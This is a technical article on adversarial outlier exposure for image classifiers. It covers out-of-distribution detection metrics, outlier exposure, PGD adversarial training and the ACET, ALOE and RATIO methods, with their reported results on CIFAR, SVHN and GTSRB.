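# Adversarial outlier exposure: training image classifiers to stay unconfident on attacked out-of-distribution inputs

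## Confident mistakes on unfamiliar images, and training on outliers

Adversarial outlier exposure trains an image classifier to give low confidence to images that belong to none of its classes, even when an attacker has slightly altered them to make it confident. It combines two older techniques. Outlier exposure shows the network many images from outside its classes during training and penalises confidence on them. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered copy.

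Classifiers need such a method because a network with ten classes returns one of the ten for any image. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, will label a photograph of a mailbox as a traffic sign. Images from the distribution that the classifier learned to label are called in-distribution inputs, and test images that belong to none of its classes are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. "Outlier" means only an OOD example used in training, a usage that Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) adopt in *ATOM* to distinguish training data from test data.

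Most of the experiments use datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, and four of these datasets recur. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. None of these classes is also in CIFAR-10, but some are similar, such as pickup trucks. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and its classes are the ten digits. 80 Million Tiny Images was collected from the web and was for years the usual source of outliers, but its creators later withdrew it.

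### Confidence as a detector

A classifier with K classes computes a score $z_k$, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The exponential exaggerates small differences between logits, so a small lead can produce high confidence. With ten classes, a logit that is 3 higher than the other nine, all tied, gets a probability of 69%, and a lead of 7 gives 99%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

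Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found worse cases by searching for them deliberately. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that people cannot recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so each class receives a region much larger than the one its real examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence while looking nothing like the class.

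Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower confidence than correctly classified in-distribution ones, even when both confidences are high. A detector can therefore accept an image if its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold and reject it otherwise. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and this simple rule was still a hard baseline to beat.

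### Measuring a detector

The two most common measures are AUROC and the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50%. The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

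A small example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier gives eighteen of twenty in-distribution images a confidence between 0.91 and 0.98, and the other two 0.70 and 0.45. It gives five OOD images 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.85.

- For AUROC, compare every in-distribution image with every OOD image, which makes 100 pairs. The eighteen confident images win all 90 of their pairs, the image at 0.70 wins three, and the image at 0.45 wins one. AUROC is 94%.
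- For FPR, accept 95% of the in-distribution images, or nineteen of the twenty. The threshold has to sit just below 0.70. The OOD images at 0.75 and 0.85 pass too, so FPR is 40%.

The same detector has an excellent AUROC but a rather high FPR. If an attacker raises the confidence on all five OOD images to 0.99, every pair is ranked wrongly, so AUROC drops to 0% and FPR rises to 100%. An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones, which is worse than random guessing.

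Researchers still report both numbers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages each over six conditions, one without an attack and five with different attacks.

### Outlier exposure

Training a classifier on unfamiliar images can lower its confidence on them. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding their fooling images to the training data as an extra class and retraining the network. This did not help on handwritten digits. After fifteen rounds of attack and retraining, an evolutionary algorithm still found new images that fooled the latest network. But on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The team suspected that a network can tell synthetic patterns from natural photographs more easily than from digits.

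Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a large and varied set of real images instead, and gave the network no additional class. Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on labelled images, which falls as the network gives the correct class more probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output on an outlier and the uniform distribution, which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With ten classes that minimum is about 2.30, while an output with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives about 4.15. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the outlier term. The team used 0.5 for images, chosen so that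 classification accuracy hardly changed.

In the main experiments, they fine-tuned a normally trained network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The CIFAR collections are labelled subsets of that dataset, so they first removed every CIFAR image from it. AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, averaged over test sets that shared no images with the outliers. The training also helped with some unfamiliar kinds of outliers. An SVHN classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs.

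Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positive class. Their false positive rate of 9.5% for CIFAR-10 is therefore the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and it is not comparable to the FPR defined above. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Plain outlier exposure can reduce accuracy on unusual images of known classes, which the standard test set does not measure. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) trained on CIFAR-10 with outliers detected new classes better on most benchmarks, but lost over 10% in accuracy on images of the known classes that came from a different source or had a different appearance. The paper explains that training for uncertainty over a broad set of inputs also makes the network uncertain about unusual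 pictures of things it should recognise. This is compatible with the negligible loss that Hendrycks and colleagues aimed for, because they meant accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image to cause a large change in the network's output. The perturbation budget limits the size of the change to the image, measured by a chosen norm, to a radius ε. Under the L-infinity norm, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. The usual budget of 8/255 lets the attack change every pixel at once by up to eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, about 3% of the full range. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attack can alter a few pixels heavily if it leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

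The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows for an L-infinity budget:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, holding the network's weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and return to step 2.

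In symbols, with Π for the pull back into the allowed set around x, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around this search. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

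The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights θ to make that worst loss small. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed copies instead of the originals.

If the inner search found the true maximum, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed attack works. PGD can't guarantee this because the loss has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest it does well enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. When they trained networks with a weaker search, a single large gradient step at a large budget, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

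The protection was substantial but incomplete. The CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps at a perturbation budget of 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack. A wide network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

### Attacking the detector

An attack on a classifier is meant to produce a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, whereas an attack on a detector is meant to change the confidence score, regardless of which class ranks first. In the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) treat resistance to attacks on detectors as a separate problem, which they call robust OOD detection. Both kinds of attack can use the same search algorithms, but attacks on detectors use the gradient of the detector's score instead of the gradient of the classification loss.

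An attacker can make a detector wrongly accept an outlier or wrongly reject a familiar input. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both errors with road signs. Perturbing an image of a mailbox can make the detector accept it, and the classifier may then label it a stop sign. Perturbing an image of a real stop sign can make the detector reject it, so the vehicle fails to act on it. The attack uses PGD steps to concentrate the classifier's output on a few classes for the mailbox, and to flatten the output towards uniform for the stop sign.

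Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also flag images that attack the classifier. The road-sign paper argues that it should not, because a cat with invisible noise added is still a cat. In its CIFAR-10 test with a budget of 1/255, a network trained with outlier exposure rejected only about 12% of such images, at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean ones. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, take the opposite view and test sixteen detectors on this task. They also point out that OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite, leaves out adversarial examples. Calling a detector "adversarially robust" can therefore mean either that it flags attacks on the classifier or that it withstands attacks on itself. Adversarial outlier exposure deals with attacks on the detector, especially those that make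 an OOD input look familiar.

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) gave early evidence that such attacks succeed. On its example images, a CIFAR-10 model had a mean confidence of 0.99 for familiar pictures and 0.53 for OOD ones. After an attack on the OOD pictures, their mean confidence rose to 1.00, and the model labelled all of them "cat". Detectors that caught close to 85% of unmodified OOD inputs missed up to 99.8% of attacked ones. Ordinary adversarial training did not solve the problem. Against networks trained this way, attacks starting from OOD images reached their target class up to four times as often as those starting from in-distribution images.

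Outlier exposure fails in the same way, and Chen and colleagues measured by how much in the ATOM experiments. They trained networks with outlier exposure, then attacked the OOD test images and left the in-distribution images clean. The attack had full access to the weights and ran forty PGD steps of 1/255 within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It maximised the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which outlier exposure minimises. Each result is an average over six OOD test sets and comes from a single training run.

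| In-distribution set | FPR at 95% TPR, clean | FPR at 95% TPR, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.66% | 99.94% | 98.82% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.21% | 100.00% | 88.05% | 0.94% |
| SVHN | 0.60% | 69.36% | 99.88% | 52.19% |

Under attack, the CIFAR-10 detector goes from accepting about one OOD image in 27 to accepting practically all of them. A network without outlier training accepted 50.54% of the clean OOD images and 100% of the attacked ones, so outlier exposure gave almost no benefit under attack. The SVHN detector held up somewhat better, perhaps because house numbers are easier to tell from the natural photographs in its test sets. In the road-sign paper, which attacked in-distribution and OOD images together, even a perturbation budget of 1/255 raised the share of OOD images accepted on CIFAR-10 from 4.47% to 99.99%.

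This is unsurprising given the training objective, whose second term trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on each outlier in the collection, but does not constrain its output on images whose pixels differ from the outlier's by a few brightness levels. Adversarial outlier exposure, of which ACET is an early example, adds the inner maximization of adversarial training to that term, so that the term applies to the worst-case image near each outlier.

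## Attacking the outliers during training

Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) lowers the network's confidence at the highest-confidence point that PGD can find near each outlier. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proposed ACET in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, after proving that a large class of neural networks makes predictions with almost 100% confidence on inputs far enough from the training data.

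### Why confidence rises far from the data

The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Standard convolutional and residual networks belong to this class. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logit of class k is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

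$$f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

Take any input x and multiply all its pixel values by a factor α. As α grows, the scaled input crosses from one region to another, but it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and a straight line cannot re-enter a convex region. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate of $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ per unit of α. The class with the highest rate pulls away from the rest, and the softmax turns its growing lead into certainty. For almost every x there is a class k with

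$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows without limit}$$

For example, suppose the logits of two classes grow by 2.0 and 1.5 per unit of α, ignoring the constant terms. At α = 20, the first logit is 10 higher than the second, which gives a confidence of 99.995%.

The theorem requires only that no region gives two classes exactly the same vector $v_k$. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild and know of no way to make training violate it deliberately. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, slows the rise in confidence but leaves the limit at 1. The problem is specific to the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training examples, so far from the data all the logits approach zero and the probabilities approach 1/K.

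ACET cannot remove this behaviour. Its attack stays within a small ball around each outlier, and every outlier is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the training loss depends only on the network's output in a bounded part of the input space. Training can make the network unconfident there, but at best this moves the overconfidence further out, because the trained network is still a ReLU network and the theorem applies whatever its weights, apart from the exception above.

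That may be enough for image classifiers, because valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. The theorem still suggests that nothing in ordinary training keeps confidence low away from the data. ACET is meant to keep it low within the valid pixel range.

### One training step

ACET minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

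The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled images. In the second term, z is an outlier and u is a perturbed copy of it. The maximum over k selects the class that the network favours at u, so it gives the logarithm of the network's confidence there. The maximum over u is the inner attack.

Hein and colleagues used artificial noise as outliers. They wanted a method that made no assumption about which unfamiliar images would turn up later. One step works as follows:

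1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy loss on them, without any attack.
2. Make an equal number of noise images (λ = 1). For half of them, take training images and shuffle their pixels. For the other half, draw every pixel value uniformly at random.
3. Blur each noise image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation lies between 1.0 and 2.5, which gives it larger patches of similar colour. Then stretch the contrast back to the full range.
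4. Run 40 PGD steps of size 0.0075 on each noise image to raise the network's confidence, keeping every pixel value within 0.3 of where it started.
5. Add the log-confidence at the worst point found to the loss, and update the weights on the total.

The budget of 0.3 lets each colour value move by about 76 steps on the 255-step scale, almost ten times the usual 8. An attack this large could make an outlier photograph resemble one of the classes, and the outlier term would then work against the classification term. This almost never happens with noise. The attacked noise images that Hein and colleagues print still look like noise, with no visible digit or animal.

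Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) is the same training as ACET without the attack in step 4. It serves as the control, because any gap between the two comes from the attack. CEDA differs from outlier exposure in that it uses noise instead of photographs as outliers and penalises the log-confidence instead of the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution.

### Detection with noise as the only outliers

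The table gives AUROC for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack on the test noise uses the same budget as in training but takes 200 steps, five times as many. The natural images are all clean.

| OOD test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, clean | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise, attacked | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
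| Classroom photographs | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet without CIFAR-10-like classes | 85.8% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

CEDA detects clean noise perfectly, but on attacked noise it does no better than a network trained without outliers. Its mean confidence on attacked noise is 98.5%, compared with 11.2% for ACET; the lowest possible value is 10%. Networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100 show the same pattern. The exception is MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, where CEDA scored 99.8% on attacked noise and ACET 99.2%. Test error hardly differed between the three kinds of training.

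For the CIFAR-10 network, training on noise barely improved detection of most natural images, with or without the attack. AUROC on CIFAR-100 stays near 85% in all three columns, and the results for classroom and ImageNet photographs are similar. Among the natural sets, detection improved only on SVHN, possibly because a blurry close-up of a house number is more like smoothed noise than a photograph of a classroom is. Noise outliers were more useful when the in-distribution images were simple. For a network trained on SVHN, ACET cut the mean confidence on classroom photographs from 72.2% to 14.8%.

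The 99.9% figure therefore applies only to noise. Hein and colleagues did not attack natural OOD images, and a network that accepts many of them unmodified seems unlikely to reject them after an attack. Later work kept the ACET objective but replaced the noise with large collections of photographs.

ACET training also lowered the network's confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, which its designers had not aimed for. When they attacked these images to change the predicted class, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the ordinary network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, and the ACET network's was 63.3%. This reduction was not enough to detect such attacks, since the AUROC was 51.2%, but the ACET network was not trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

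### How far out the effect reaches

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem. They took 10,000 uniform noise images, multiplied each by a growing factor α, and recorded the smallest α at which the network became 99.9% confident. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images. They also clipped these inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and counted how many still received a confidence above 95%.

| Training set | Median α, ordinary | Median α, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
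|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Scaling the inputs made the classifiers nearly certain in every case, as the theorem predicts. ACET usually raised the scaling factor required, enormously on MNIST but less than twofold on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it did not raise the factor, but it removed every overconfident prediction once the scaled inputs were clipped to the box of valid images. ACET can therefore be fully effective inside that box and have no measurable effect outside it.

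Later training methods did not change this. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) measured the confidence of several CIFAR-10 networks while moving away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions. All but two of the networks approached 100% confidence far away, even those that started with low confidence. Of the two exceptions, only ProoD, the paper's own method, comes with a guarantee.

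ProoD gets its guarantee from a change in architecture. A second network estimates the probability p(in | x) that an input is in-distribution, and the final output mixes the classifier's answer with the uniform distribution:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{in})\,p(\text{in} \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\bigr)$$

All weights in the last layer of the second network are negative. The ReLU units feeding that layer can't output negative numbers, and the output of at least one of them normally grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The negative weights then push p(in | x) toward zero, so the final confidence falls toward 1/K whatever the classifier predicts. The proof fails in any direction where none of these outputs grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions with gradient steps and found none in 100 attempts.

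### Which loss the inner attack should raise

ACET as first published uses the maximal log-confidence as its loss on outliers. Most later versions use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, as outlier exposure does. Both losses reach their minimum when every class has probability 1/K. Away from that minimum, the inner attack, which searches for the point with the highest loss, can find a different point depending on which loss it uses.

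A ten-class classifier might give one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. Or it might give nine classes about 0.111 each and the last class 0.000000001.

| Output | Cross-entropy to uniform | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 0.91, nine at 0.01 | 4.15 | 0.91 |
| Nine classes at 0.111, one at 10⁻⁹ | 4.05 | 0.11 |

A detector that thresholds confidence would probably accept the first image and would certainly reject the second, yet their cross-entropies are almost equal. If the smallest probability in the second output drops to 10⁻¹⁰, its cross-entropy rises to 4.28 and exceeds that of the first. The cross-entropy averages −log p over all classes, so a network can make it large by giving one class a tiny probability, without favouring any other class. An attack that maximises this loss may find such a point and miss a confident one nearby. The training step then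 corrects an output that the detector would have rejected anyway, while the confident output goes uncorrected.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, chose the cross-entropy over the maximal log-confidence because, in their experience, the latter is harder to optimise. They do not say why, but the gradients suggest a reason. If p is the confidence, the derivative with respect to the favoured class's logit is 1 − p for the log-confidence and p − 1/K for the cross-entropy. With ten classes, when the attack has pushed an outlier to 99% confidence, these are 0.01 and 0.89. The log-confidence therefore gives the weakest correction on the outliers where the classifier is most confident.

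The log-confidence suits the attack better than the cross-entropy, although the cross-entropy suits the weight update. When the output is nearly uniform, the derivative of the log-confidence is about 0.9, while the derivative of the cross-entropy is close to zero and leaves the attack little gradient to follow.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used a compromise that deals with the problem in the worked example. Their attack takes 40 steps to increase the cross-entropy, but returns the most confident image it found along the way, not the one with the highest loss. Their steps are also longer, so the search can cross almost the full width of the allowed ball, whereas the original recipe's 40 steps can only just reach its edge from the centre. They report that switching to cross-entropy improved ACET.

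It is less clear how much the choice matters. Augustin and colleagues call the difference rather small, and Bitterwolf and colleagues call it typically minor for training without an attack. The latter's results support this for clean inputs but not for attacked ones. When both methods used natural images as outliers, a CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA scored 91.8% AUROC on clean CIFAR-100 images, and one trained with outlier exposure scored 92.4%. After an attack with a budget of 0.01, the scores fell to 31.9% for CEDA and 11.0% for outlier exposure. Part of that gap may reflect the difficulty of attacking CEDA, which looked much more robust until the team also started attacks from perturbed images that had fooled other networks.

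### When the inner attack fails

Augustin and colleagues had serious trouble training ACET with natural outliers. They used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and an L2 budget of 1.0, which they describe as substantially harder than training with smoothed noise. On CIFAR-10, they could not train a ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18) that detected outliers well under attack. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 also failed, in several runs with different attack schedules and data augmentation, and they left ACET out of their comparison on that dataset.

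Training failed in two ways. In the first, the inner attack was too weak. Even 20 PGD steps often did not come close to the maximum loss, so the measured loss was small even though there were still points near the outliers where the network was confident, and the network gradually became less robust during training. The team therefore added five steps each time the learning rate was reduced, up to 40. In the second, the ResNet-50 ended training with a mean confidence close to 0.1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. With ten classes, this means the network gives a nearly uniform output on every image, which minimizes the outlier term but makes the classifier useless.

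Attacks on outliers are prone to the first failure because training rewards a constant output around each outlier. Around a labelled image, a good classifier's output is rarely constant, since it has to distinguish the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that when the output is constant, all the ReLU units in some layer can receive negative inputs and return zero, which makes the gradient with respect to the pixels exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it is, even though the network may be confident elsewhere in the ball. During training, this looks the same as an attack that fails because the network is unconfident throughout the ball.

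The same weakness can make a trained network look safe. In the ATOM experiments, Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 59.45% for ACET on CIFAR-100, averaged over six sets of OOD images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the published CIFAR-100 network again, with a much smaller budget of 0.01. They combined several versions of PGD, using up to 500 steps and varied starting points, with a gradient-free search. AUROC fell to 2.1% or less on all four of their test sets. Under the same attacks, the corresponding CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 80.5% on CIFAR-100 images and higher on the other three sets.

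Meinke and colleagues got erratic results when they retrained ACET with outliers from OpenImages, a large photograph collection. One CIFAR-10 network scored 91.3% on attacked images from a resized scene dataset, but 4.0% on attacked CIFAR-100 images and 5.6% on held-out images from OpenImages. The inner attack had probably stopped finding the confident points during training. Unfamiliar test data can't explain the 5.6% score, since those images come from the same source as the training outliers.

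Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **A smaller network.** Augustin and colleagues got ACET to work on CIFAR-10 by replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 and shortening the training from 220 to 100 epochs. The same network still failed on CIFAR-100.
- **A gradual start.** Bitterwolf and colleagues trained for two epochs on labelled images alone and four with unattacked outliers before switching the attack on. In a related method, which penalises a proven upper bound on the confidence near each outlier, they found that adding the full outlier loss at once made the network collapse to uniform outputs, from which it did not recover.
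- **Attacking half of each outlier batch.** Chen and colleagues run PGD on half of the outliers in each batch and leave the other half clean.

The half-batch rule makes the outlier loss an average of plain outlier exposure and its adversarial version, so half of this loss does not depend on the attack. If the attack gets stuck, the network still learns to be unconfident on clean outliers, and if the attack is very strong, it controls only the other half. Chen and colleagues adopted the rule to get good performance on both clean and perturbed inputs, and they do not present it as a fix for instability.

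Their CIFAR-10 results fit that purpose. With randomly chosen outliers, their network accepted 2.65% of clean OOD images at 95% TPR, against 12.28% for ACET, whose objective attacks every outlier. Under attack, their network had a better FPR than ACET (44.31% against 74.45%) but a worse AUROC (68.64% against 78.05%). The clean result can't be credited to the half-batch rule alone, because the network also has an extra output class for outliers. The rule doesn't make training reliable either, since Meinke and colleagues found that the full ATOM method, which includes it, also sometimes produced networks with almost no robustness.

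Augustin and colleagues stabilised training by attacking the labelled images as well as the outliers. Their combined method, RATIO, kept the same outlier loss and the same 20 to 40 attack steps, but the ResNet-50 networks that had failed with ACET now trained without problems on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

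## Attacking training images and outliers together

Besides stabilising training, a reason to attack the labelled images too is to keep the network confident when they are perturbed. ACET leaves them unmodified, so nothing in its loss keeps the network confident near them, and an attacker can perturb a genuine stop sign until the detector rejects it.

Chen and colleagues measure both kinds of mistake in one quantity. Let G(x) be 1 when the detector accepts an input and 0 when it rejects it. The detection error under attack is

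$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[G(x+\delta)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_{\text{out}}}\max_{\delta}\mathbf{1}[G(x+\delta)=1]\right)$$

This is the average of the share of in-distribution images that some allowed perturbation can cause to be rejected and the share of OOD images that some allowed perturbation can cause to be accepted.

The two attacks are worse in combination. Suppose a detector gives a stop sign a confidence of 0.95 and a mailbox 0.30, and an attacker can lower the sign's confidence to 0.50 or raise the mailbox's to 0.60. Either attack alone leaves the sign with the higher confidence. Together they reverse the order, so no threshold can accept the sign and reject the mailbox. A detector that withstands attacks on OOD images alone can therefore still fail when in-distribution images are attacked too.

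An attacker may also ignore the detector and try to make the classifier give a wrong label. Karunanayake and colleagues use "unified robustness" to mean a single method that handles attacks on the classifier and detects unmodified OOD inputs. They argue that one defence is easier to maintain than two. Attacking training images and outliers together has a harder goal, because the detector must also withstand attacks.

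### ALOE

Chen and colleagues call their method ALOE, for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'+\delta)\right]$$

This is the outlier exposure loss with an inner attack in each term. The weight λ is 0.5, as in outlier exposure, and the main experiments use a budget ε of 1/255. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 128 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. PGD starts from a random point in the ball and takes two steps of 1/255, which is enough to cross the ball.

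The attack on a training image raises the classification loss, whereas the attack at test time flattens the output towards uniform. Training against the first attack also protects against the second, because a network's confidence can't be lower than the probability it gives the correct class. If the highest loss anywhere in the ball around a stop sign is 0.1, the correct class has a probability of at least $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, throughout the ball, so the confidence stays above 90% too. This assumes that PGD has found the highest loss.

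The ablation adds the method's components one at a time. Chen and colleagues attacked both the in-distribution and the OOD test images, with ten PGD steps and the same budget of 1/255. They used the two CIFAR datasets and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives AUROC under attack, averaged over six OOD test sets.

| Method | Training images | Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
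|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | clean | none | 10.3% | 2.4% | 73.3% |
| Outlier exposure | clean | clean | 25.1% | 2.9% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | attacked | none | 66.7% | 41.3% | 94.8% |
| Both combined | attacked | clean | 78.4% | 53.8% | 98.4% |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | 91.3% | 61.2% | 99.0% |

Attacking the training images makes the largest difference. Without outliers, it raises AUROC by 56 points on CIFAR-10 and 39 on CIFAR-100. With clean outliers, it raises AUROC by 53 and 51 points. Adding clean outliers to adversarial training gives about 12 points on each dataset, and attacking those outliers gives 13 more on CIFAR-10 and 7 more on CIFAR-100. Comparing outlier exposure with adversarial training doesn't isolate the effect of either change, because adversarial training both attacks the training images and removes the outliers.

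The table omits the combination of attacked outliers and clean training images, which ACET uses, so it can't show how much attacking the training images contributes once the outliers are attacked. This contribution also depends on the test. Half of the attack here aims to lower the classifier's confidence on familiar images, which outlier exposure does nothing to prevent.

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, with fixed random seeds. The choice of seed is very unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points. I put less weight on the 7-point gap on CIFAR-100, and very little on the 0.6 points that separate the last two rows on GTSRB.

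A detector can also have a high AUROC but be unusable at a strict threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of the attacked in-distribution images, ALOE accepts 54% of the attacked OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100, but only 0.7% on GTSRB. GTSRB's traffic signs look alike and differ from everything in the OOD test sets, so even plain outlier exposure has an AUROC of 96.1% there.

Chen and colleagues got somewhat better results by combining ALOE with ODIN, a scoring rule that divides the logits by a large constant and changes each input slightly to raise its confidence before scoring it. AUROC rose to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and 66.6% on CIFAR-100. But their attack follows the gradient of the ordinary softmax output, so part of this gain may exist only because the attack targeted a slightly different score from ODIN's.

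### RATIO

RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, has nearly the same objective, but measures perturbations in the L2 norm and gives each side its own radius:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[\max_{\|u-x\|_2\le\epsilon_i}-\log p_y(u)\right]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_2\le\epsilon_o}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u)\right]$$

For 32-by-32 images, the radius $\epsilon_i$ around training images is 0.25 or 0.5, and the radius $\epsilon_o$ around outliers is 1.0. These budgets are larger than ALOE's. Changing all 3,072 colour values in such an image by 1/255 produces an L2 length of about 0.22, which is less than RATIO's smallest radius. Augustin and colleagues interpret λ as the ratio of OOD to in-distribution inputs that the classifier will receive in use.

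The attack on training images has only seven steps. Augustin and colleagues found that, with so few steps, PGD reaches a higher cross-entropy by maximising the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one than by maximising cross-entropy directly. They use that gap to find the perturbed image and the ordinary cross-entropy to update the weights.

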